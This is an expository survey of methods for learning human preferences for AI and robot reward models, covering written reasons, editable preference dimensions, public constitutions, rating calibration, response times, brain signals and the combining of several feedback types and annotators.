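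Annotators' reasons can reveal a disagreement that their choices hide. Suppose answer A is brief and formal, while B is long and chatty. One annotator gives brevity a weight of 2 and formality a weight of −1, and another gives brevity −1 and formality 2. A is worth 1 point more than B to both, so both choose A. But between a brief, chatty answer and a long, formal one, the first annotator prefers the brief one by 3 points and the second prefers the long one by 3. A developer who had seen only their choices between A and B would not know they disagreed, but a sentence from each explaining the choice would have revealed it.

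Reasons can also show that people disagree about less than their choices suggest. Two people who choose different replies to the grieving user may both want warmth and brevity and differ only about religion. The developer could then train on the wishes they share and personalise the religious content, instead of treating their preferences as opposites.

But combining people's reasons can give a different result from combining their verdicts. Suppose three annotators accept a message only if it neither leaks nor omits anything:

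| | Leaks? | Omits? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | No | No | Yes |
| Second annotator | Yes | No | No |
| Third annotator | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | No | No | No |

Most of them see no leak and most see no omission, yet most reject the message. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A developer who collects reasons therefore has to decide whether to count votes on the reasons or on the answers. None of the experiments above tested whether written reasons lead to a fairer compromise between people who disagree.

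### Preferences that people can edit

Wojtowicz and colleagues turn a person's choices into a description that the person can correct. They have a language model write reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, and then they group the reasons into a short list of named dimensions, such as emotional depth, action and humour for films. The method finds a direction for each dimension in the 4,096 numbers that represent an option, so a person's preferences become ten named weights.

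After each choice, the person sees three statements about what the choice suggests, such as that they love emotional films. In one version, they keep or delete each statement. In another, they change its strength on a five-step scale from "skip" to "love". The fitting then minimises

loss on the choices + (λ / 2) × |w|² + (μ / 2) × |w − s|²

where w is the list of weights and s is the list implied by the person's edits. The last term pulls the weights towards what the person said, but a growing number of choices can outweigh it.

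The researchers tested this on 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films, with 20 choices each. For people who only made choices, the ten named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than ten random directions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Ten unnamed directions from a standard statistical method did about as well as the named ones on films and slightly worse on dilemmas, so the main advantage of naming the dimensions is that people can read and correct them.

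| Further gain from people's edits | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or delete | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Change the strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The −0.7 could be due to chance. But people clearly preferred the film summaries that used their deletions to those that didn't, so someone's approval of a description is weak evidence that it predicts what they will choose. The edits helped most when people had made only a few choices, so they are attractive for new users.

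Shared named dimensions would also let a developer see where people differ, which the unnamed components of low-rank reward models often don't allow. But people can't express a taste that the dimensions leave out, and the same is true of those components. The method's 15 dimensions for chatbot answers captured only 6% of the variation between answers, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films, and the researchers didn't test the chatbot dimensions with people.

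### Principles that the public writes

People can also state general rules instead of judging answers. In the Collective Constitutional AI project, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans in 2023 to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic then trained a model, using a language model to compare answers according to the chosen principles.

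The voting software sorted participants into two groups with different voting patterns and favoured statements that both groups supported. A statement's score is roughly the product of the two groups' levels of agreement. If 95% of one group and 35% of the other support a statement, it scores 0.33. A statement with 60% support in each group scores 0.36 and ranks higher, although its average support is lower. Ranking statements this way resembles maximising Nash welfare and protects a small group from a large one.

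The resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles and did equally well on tests of language and maths. However, the scoring excludes the statements that divide the public most, so the finished list gives little guidance on those disputes. Broad principles also leave much to interpretation, so two people who both vote for respecting religious beliefs may still want different replies to the grieving user.

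A later exercise combined principles with examples. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank answers to contested prompts and explain their rankings. It compared the results with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and changed parts of the document. OpenAI, not the participants, chose which changes to adopt.

### Reasons invented after the choice

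People don't always know why they chose something. In a classic experiment, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and they gave other reasons. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether annotators do something similar. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and explained some of their choices. For four pairs, the explanation page secretly presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen.

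Participants failed to point out 91% of these 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's name to the planet Venus. They praised the other answer as specific and accurate when it was shown to them, although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

The page showed only one answer, so people couldn't compare it with the other, and some may have noticed the swap without objecting. Across the study, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and some explanations matched the original choice. Many pairs may also have been close, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. The experiment shows that an explanation is poor evidence of what caused a choice, but it can still contain a claim that others can check, such as an annotator's comment that a message reveals a bank balance.

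Wu recommends asking annotators to state their criteria before they choose. Keeping both answers on the screen while they write would also make mix-ups less likely.

### Who interprets the words, and whose words count

Nearly all these methods use a language model to interpret people's words, and the model may substitute ordinary preferences for unusual ones. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* reports that FLEX handles widely held preferences well but fails on personal or counterintuitive ones. For example, someone who worries only about one old laptop may not want the robot to avoid every phone and calculator. FLEX also doesn't account for how strongly people feel, so it treats "stay even further away" like "stay away". Showing people how their words were interpreted, as Wojtowicz and colleagues do, gives them a chance to correct mistakes.

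Written feedback may also favour people who write well. Each comparison counts once, but a detailed comment gives a language model more information than a vague one. Tamber and colleagues had a language model flag unspecific explanations, reviewed the annotators with many flags, and removed all feedback from those they confirmed as low-quality. This catches careless work, but it could also exclude someone who judges privacy well and struggles to explain their judgements in English. They also required annotators to be fluent in English. Clicking on ready-made statements is easier than writing comments, but a language model decides which statements people can choose from.

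Written feedback takes time to write and computing to process. For the smaller of Wang and colleagues' reward models, each training step took 26% longer than with verdicts alone, and comparing the critiques required paid calls to another company's model. Their system needed human critiques for only 22% of its training pairs. A developer with a limited budget could also request explanations for only some pairs, starting with those on which annotators disagree.

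## What can ratings, demonstrations, corrections and bodily signals add?

Besides comparing answers and writing comments, people can show what they want by scoring an answer on a scale, demonstrating a task to a robot, pushing its arm aside or switching it off. They also give some signals without meaning to, such as hesitating before a choice. To learn one reward from all of these, a developer needs a common way to interpret them.

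### Feedback as a choice among options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options. Each option stands for some behaviour, and people choose an option more often the better that behaviour is:

P(choice) = e^(β × reward of the chosen behaviour) / sum over all options of e^(β × reward of that option's behaviour)

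Here β sets how reliably people choose the better option. At 0 they choose at random, and at very high values they almost always choose the best option. For a comparison between two options, β = 1 gives the Bradley–Terry model.

| Feedback type | Options | Behaviour the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two outputs shown | The chosen output |
| Demonstration | Everything the person could have shown | What they showed |
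| Correction | Every push they could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Off switch | Switch off or do nothing | Stopping there, or carrying on |
| Reward or punishment | Reward or punish | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |

The last row is based on evidence that people reward and punish a robot relative to their expectations, so one person can reward the same performance that another punishes.

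A correction can be more informative than a comparison. Suppose a robot arm passes close to a vase, and a person can leave the arm alone or push it 10 cm or 20 cm further from the vase. They push it 10 cm. If they wanted as much distance as possible, so that the three paths were worth 0, 1 and 2 points, they would make this choice 24% of the time. If 10 cm were ideal and the paths were worth 0, 1 and 0, they would make it 58% of the time. The push is therefore evidence that 10 cm is enough. A comparison between the original path and the 10 cm path couldn't show this, because the 10 cm path is worth 1 point more under both rewards.

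The extra information comes from the pushes the person didn't make, which nobody observes. If the person couldn't reach any further, the robot would draw the wrong conclusion, a risk Jeon and colleagues acknowledge. Some methods avoid this risk by treating a correction as an ordinary comparison between the robot's path and the improved one, but this discards the extra information.

The type of feedback a person chooses can itself be informative. If someone switches a robot off instead of correcting it, that suggests a small adjustment wouldn't have been enough.

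### A noise level for each feedback type

If the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, the developer can multiply their probabilities and look for the reward that makes the product largest. Each type of feedback needs its own β because some types are harder to give. For example, steering a robot arm through a task takes more skill than picking the better of two videos.

For example, suppose a person values a smooth path 2 points more than a jerky one, but awkward controls make their demonstration jerky. They then watch both paths and choose the smooth one. For simplicity, we treat the demonstration as a choice between the same two paths and consider only the true reward and its exact opposite. With β = 1 for the comparison, it favours the true reward by e², or about 7 to 1. If the developer assumes β = 0.5 for demonstrations, the jerky one favours the opposite reward by only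 about 2.7 to 1, so the comparison still outweighs it. If the developer assumes β = 5, the demonstration favours the opposite reward by about 22,000 to 1 and outweighs the comparison.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found the same asymmetry in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. If a person never errs, no reward fits their choices better than the true one, whatever β the developer assumes. If the person does err, the probability of their mistake under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They therefore advise developers who are unsure to guess a low β.

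They also suggest measuring β by asking people to pursue a known goal. In their simulations, five responses to each of four known rewards gave an estimate that worked about as well as the true value. Always assuming β = 1 did much worse when the feedback was very noisy. Fitting β also helped in a user study, even though real people's mistakes don't follow the formula exactly. But the method assumes people are as consistent when pursuing an assigned goal as when pursuing their own.

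### Six feedback types, all simulated

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six types of feedback across ten simulated environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. The researchers simulated all the feedback instead of collecting it from people. They knew each environment's true reward and had trained expert agents on it, so they could calculate what an ideal annotator would answer. They did this for 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps, taken from agents at different stages of training.

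| Feedback type | How the researchers simulated it |
|---|---|
| Rating | The clip's total reward, sorted into ten bands of equal width |
| Comparison | The clip with the higher total, leaving out near ties |
| Demonstration | The best expert's run from the same starting point, treated as better than random behaviour |
| Correction | The same expert run, treated as better than the original clip |
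| Description | The average reward of a cluster of similar moments |
| Descriptive preference | The cluster with the higher average |

The two descriptive types generally produced the best agents, though demonstrations did best in a swimming task. Descriptions were also the most robust when the researchers added errors. Other types matched or beat comparisons in many environments, so performance alone doesn't justify the usual preference for comparisons.

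The success of descriptions should be treated with caution because they were simulated. Each one gives the reward for a particular kind of moment, while a rating gives one number for 50 steps. To provide these descriptions, an annotator would have to accurately score 10,000 clusters of joint angles and movements, and Metz and colleagues concede that descriptions would be hard to collect from people. Giving every feedback type the same number of examples also ignores human effort, since demonstrating a task takes much longer than rating a clip.

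The learned rewards that matched the true reward most closely didn't always produce the best agents. In one task, a simulated humanoid reached nearly expert performance with learned rewards that correlated only weakly with the true one. Developers therefore need to test a feedback type by training an agent with it, not only by checking the reward model's accuracy.

The researchers combined the feedback types by averaging the six reward models' scores. The combined reward matched the best single type with the running cheetah, but with the two-legged walker it did no better than the average single type, and sometimes worse. Giving more weight to the reward models with lower uncertainty didn't solve the problem. A model's uncertainty is different from the noise level β, because a model can have very low uncertainty about a reward it learned from misleading feedback.

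In earlier trials with the cheetah, every pair of feedback types without corrections did better than either type alone. Corrections were the weakest type there, and combinations that included them did worse. Adding a feedback type can therefore make the result worse, at least when the developer simply averages the scores.

### Few demonstrations or many comparisons

Comparisons look better in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Machine teaching is the study of which feedback a teacher who already knows the reward should give a learner. The researchers assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features and, in this analysis, that the teacher never errs. Each comparison then rules out every set of weights that would rank the two behaviours the other way. The volume occupied by the remaining sets of weights measures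 how uncertain the learner still is.

With unlimited feedback of one type, comparisons left the least uncertainty about the reward, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the least uncertainty. One demonstration shows that the action at each step was at least as good as every alternative, while a comparison adds a single condition on the reward.

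Demonstrations lose their advantage because they show only the best behaviour. Suppose a robot can take three routes, worth 3, 2 and 0 points. A perfect teacher always demonstrates the first, so the robot can't learn from demonstrations on this map which of the other two is better. If someone later blocks the best route, the robot has to guess. Comparisons can rank all three routes. Teaching in several environments also helps, because a new map may force the teacher to choose between the other routes.

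These results are compatible with those of Metz and colleagues, who measured how well agents performed in the environment where they had learned the reward. An agent that only needs the best route can do well there without knowing how the other routes rank. Corrections might also do better in a model that includes the pushes people didn't make, since Larian and colleagues count each correction as one comparison.

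The result for small budgets supports starting with demonstrations and then refining with comparisons, as InstructGPT's developers did. Jeon and colleagues found that this order worked best in their simulations. But Ghosal and colleagues found that when people err often, comparisons are more informative than demonstrations, even if both have the same β. The best order therefore depends on how well people can demonstrate the task.

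### What ratings add, and why scales differ

Unlike comparisons, ratings can distinguish an annotator who finds two answers poor (1 and 2) from one who finds them good (4 and 5). They can therefore provide the common reference point that an egalitarian needs, and can also show how much better one answer is than another.

Both uses require people to mean the same thing by the same number. Suppose one annotator rates answer A at 1 and answer B at 5, while two others each rate A at 4 and B at 3. B has the higher average, 3.7 to 3.0, although two of the three prefer A. If the first annotator has far more at stake, as the students who needed the Pell Grant did, B is the right choice. If they just like using the ends of the scale, averaging gives them undue influence.

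Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, measured such habits by having the same experts rate and compare the same pictures. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting judged 150 works in three categories, with a panel of five for each. They rated brushwork, colour, composition, mood and overall quality from 1 to 5. After a two-day break, they compared pairs on the same five qualities, with ties allowed.

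The experts' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert gave extreme scores (1 or 5) 10% of the time, and another 81%. The panels judged different paintings, which may explain part of the spread in averages but is unlikely to explain an eightfold difference in extreme scores. These differences remained even though every expert had studied reference paintings for each score and could look at them again while rating.

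The experts agreed more closely when they compared paintings than when they rated them. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings, the rankings from comparisons scored 0.795 and those from ratings 0.697. When the researchers converted the ratings into choices on the same pairs, all five experts agreed on 29% of pairs, compared with 42% for direct comparisons. Every expert did the ratings first, which may have helped them make the comparisons.

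Comparisons also took far more work, about 108 hours in total compared with seven for ratings. One expert's comparisons took around seven hours and produced a ranking that correlated 0.86 with the full panel's ranking. Three experts' ratings took about an hour and a half in total and correlated 0.91 with the full panel's ratings. The two correlations are measured against different references, and fewer comparisons might have been enough, but a developer with a small budget could still reasonably prefer ratings.

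A simple way to calibrate ratings is to subtract each person's average and divide by the spread of their ratings. This corrects for people who rate harshly or favor extreme scores, but it can also remove real differences. Someone who received only bad answers would look like a harsh rater. Someone whom the system serves badly would end up with the same average as everyone else, so an egalitarian could not use the ratings to tell who is served worst.

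Zhao and colleagues instead use the comparisons to rank the paintings and a few ratings to set the scale. For each category and quality, they choose up to six paintings that the experts rated 2, 3 or 4 with little disagreement. These paintings anchor the comparison-based scores, which a curve converts to the range from 1 to 5. With anchors, the scores from two ways of fitting the comparisons differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without them. This shows that the scale is stable but not that it is correct, since both fits used the same anchors.

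The anchors also come from paintings on which the experts agreed, so they show what a 4 means for an uncontroversial painting. The method still gives a divisive painting a single score. A chatbot developer could use anchors to check whether two annotators use the scale the same way, then keep their calibrated ratings separate where their tastes differ.

### Response time as a clue to strength

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. The drift-diffusion model, a standard model in psychology, explains this by treating a decision between two options, A and B, as a gradual build-up of evidence. The evidence starts at 0 and drifts towards A at a speed equal to the reward gap, while random noise pushes it both ways. The person chooses A if the evidence reaches ½ first and B if it reaches −½ first.

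With these boundaries, the chance of choosing A is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) and *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) both build on this connection. The times add information because

average choice / average time = reward gap

where a choice of A counts as ½ and a choice of B as −½. For a gap of 1, the average choice is 0.23 and the average time is 0.23 units. For a gap of 4, they are 0.48 and 0.12. Times are most useful for strong preferences. Doubling the gap from 4 to 8 raises the share of choices for A only from 98.2% to 99.97%, but it nearly halves the average time.

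Many datasets already contain time stamps, so response times can take little extra effort to collect. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), they often correlate with the reward gaps that models infer from choices alone. The response times in the kidney studies are consistent with this.

But people also take longer because an answer is long, because they read slowly or because they are interrupted. Someone who clicks without reading responds very fast, which would count as a strong preference under the model. Response times therefore need calibration for each person, as ratings do, and for the length of the text.

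Response times also don't remove the problem of conflicting tastes. *Preference Learning with Response Time* assumes that everyone shares one reward, but in the college chatbot example, 80% of students lose 1 point from reading about the grant and 20% gain 20 points. If everyone follows the model, the pooled average choice is −0.085 and the pooled average time is 0.19, so the formula gives a gap of −0.45. The true average is +3.2. Dividing by a time can't change the sign of the average choice, so the pooled estimate still favours leaving the grant out.

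Estimating the gap separately for each group and then averaging would give the right answer. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) takes a similar approach, using a model that adapts to new people from examples of their feedback, without retraining. The paper proves that such a model can't adapt to every possible new reward from choices alone, and that adding response times removes this obstacle. The proof assumes that decisions follow the drift-diffusion model and that several annotators share each type of reward, so the developer still needs to know whose answers belong together.

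### Brain responses to errors

When people see a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response, called an error-related potential, within a fraction of a second. Electrodes on the scalp can pick it up, and a program called a decoder estimates the probability that a recording contains one. People could therefore give a robot feedback just by watching it.

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tested this with public recordings of 12 people who had watched a real robot make mistakes. For each person, they trained a decoder on the other 11 people's recordings. Most decoders were right 70% to 90% of the time, but a few did barely better than chance.

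The robot being trained was a simulated arm, which had to pick up a can and carry it past four obstacles. During training, the researchers replayed the old recordings through the decoder and added a reward of 1 minus the estimated probability of an error. The brain signals came from real people, but nobody watched the simulated arm. The experiment therefore shows that an arm can learn from a noisy signal of this kind, but it doesn't test whether watching the arm would produce useful brain signals.

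Late in training, the arm succeeded 39% of the time with the decoded brain signals, 54% of the time with a detailed reward that the researchers designed by hand, and never when it was rewarded only for finishing the task and avoiding collisions. The researchers describe the first two results as comparable, which seems generous given the gap of 15 percentage points.

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025) used the same recordings with another simulated arm and trained it for longer. Without brain signals, the arm succeeded 22% of the time. Multiplying the brain-signal reward by 0.3 before adding it raised this to 37%, but a weight of 0.5 lowered it to 14%. The arm also had the fewest collisions at 0.5, perhaps because it had become too cautious to finish the task. In the earlier experiment, the largest weight tried, 0.7, worked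 best. The two experiments converted error probabilities into rewards differently, so their weights aren't directly comparable, and a developer can't assume that 0.3 or 0.7 would suit a new task.

These responses are involuntary, so they would be harder to fake or withhold than a comparison. An error response also depends on what the observer expected. If one person expects a robot to keep well clear of a glass and another expects it to take the shortest path, the same movement may look wrong to only one of them. The recordings came from cases where the robot had plainly made a mistake, so they can't show how to handle such a disagreement.

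### Several people and several types at once

Very little work studies both different people and different feedback types. Ghosal and colleagues study one person's noise at a time, and Metz and colleagues simulate annotators who all share one reward. In the brain-signal experiments, each of the 12 decoders trained its own robots, so nobody had to merge conflicting reactions. Zhao and colleagues come closest. Five people gave two types of feedback on the same paintings, but the study merges everything into one score.

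In principle, the common formula extends to this case. The developer gives each person a separate noise level for each type of feedback, like the reliability weights described earlier, and multiplies all the probabilities. This is reasonable if everyone shares one reward, although ten people and six types already require 60 noise levels. If people want different things, the noise levels also determine how much each person's wishes count.

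Suppose everyone in one group prefers answer A and gives a type of feedback with β = 2, while everyone in another group of the same size prefers answer B and gives a type with β = 1. The best single reward then scores A 0.42 points higher than B. With a drift penalty of 0.1, the trained policy gives A more than 60 times as often as B. A scores higher only because the developer considers the first group's type of feedback more precise.

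This could easily happen if experts give demonstrations and ordinary users click on comparisons. Jeon and colleagues list combining several people's preferences fairly as a problem their formula leaves open. A developer can at least detect the imbalance by asking some people from every group to give each type of feedback on the same material, as Zhao and colleagues did with the paintings. Fitting a separate reward for each group before combining the groups would stop a group from gaining influence just because its feedback is more precise.
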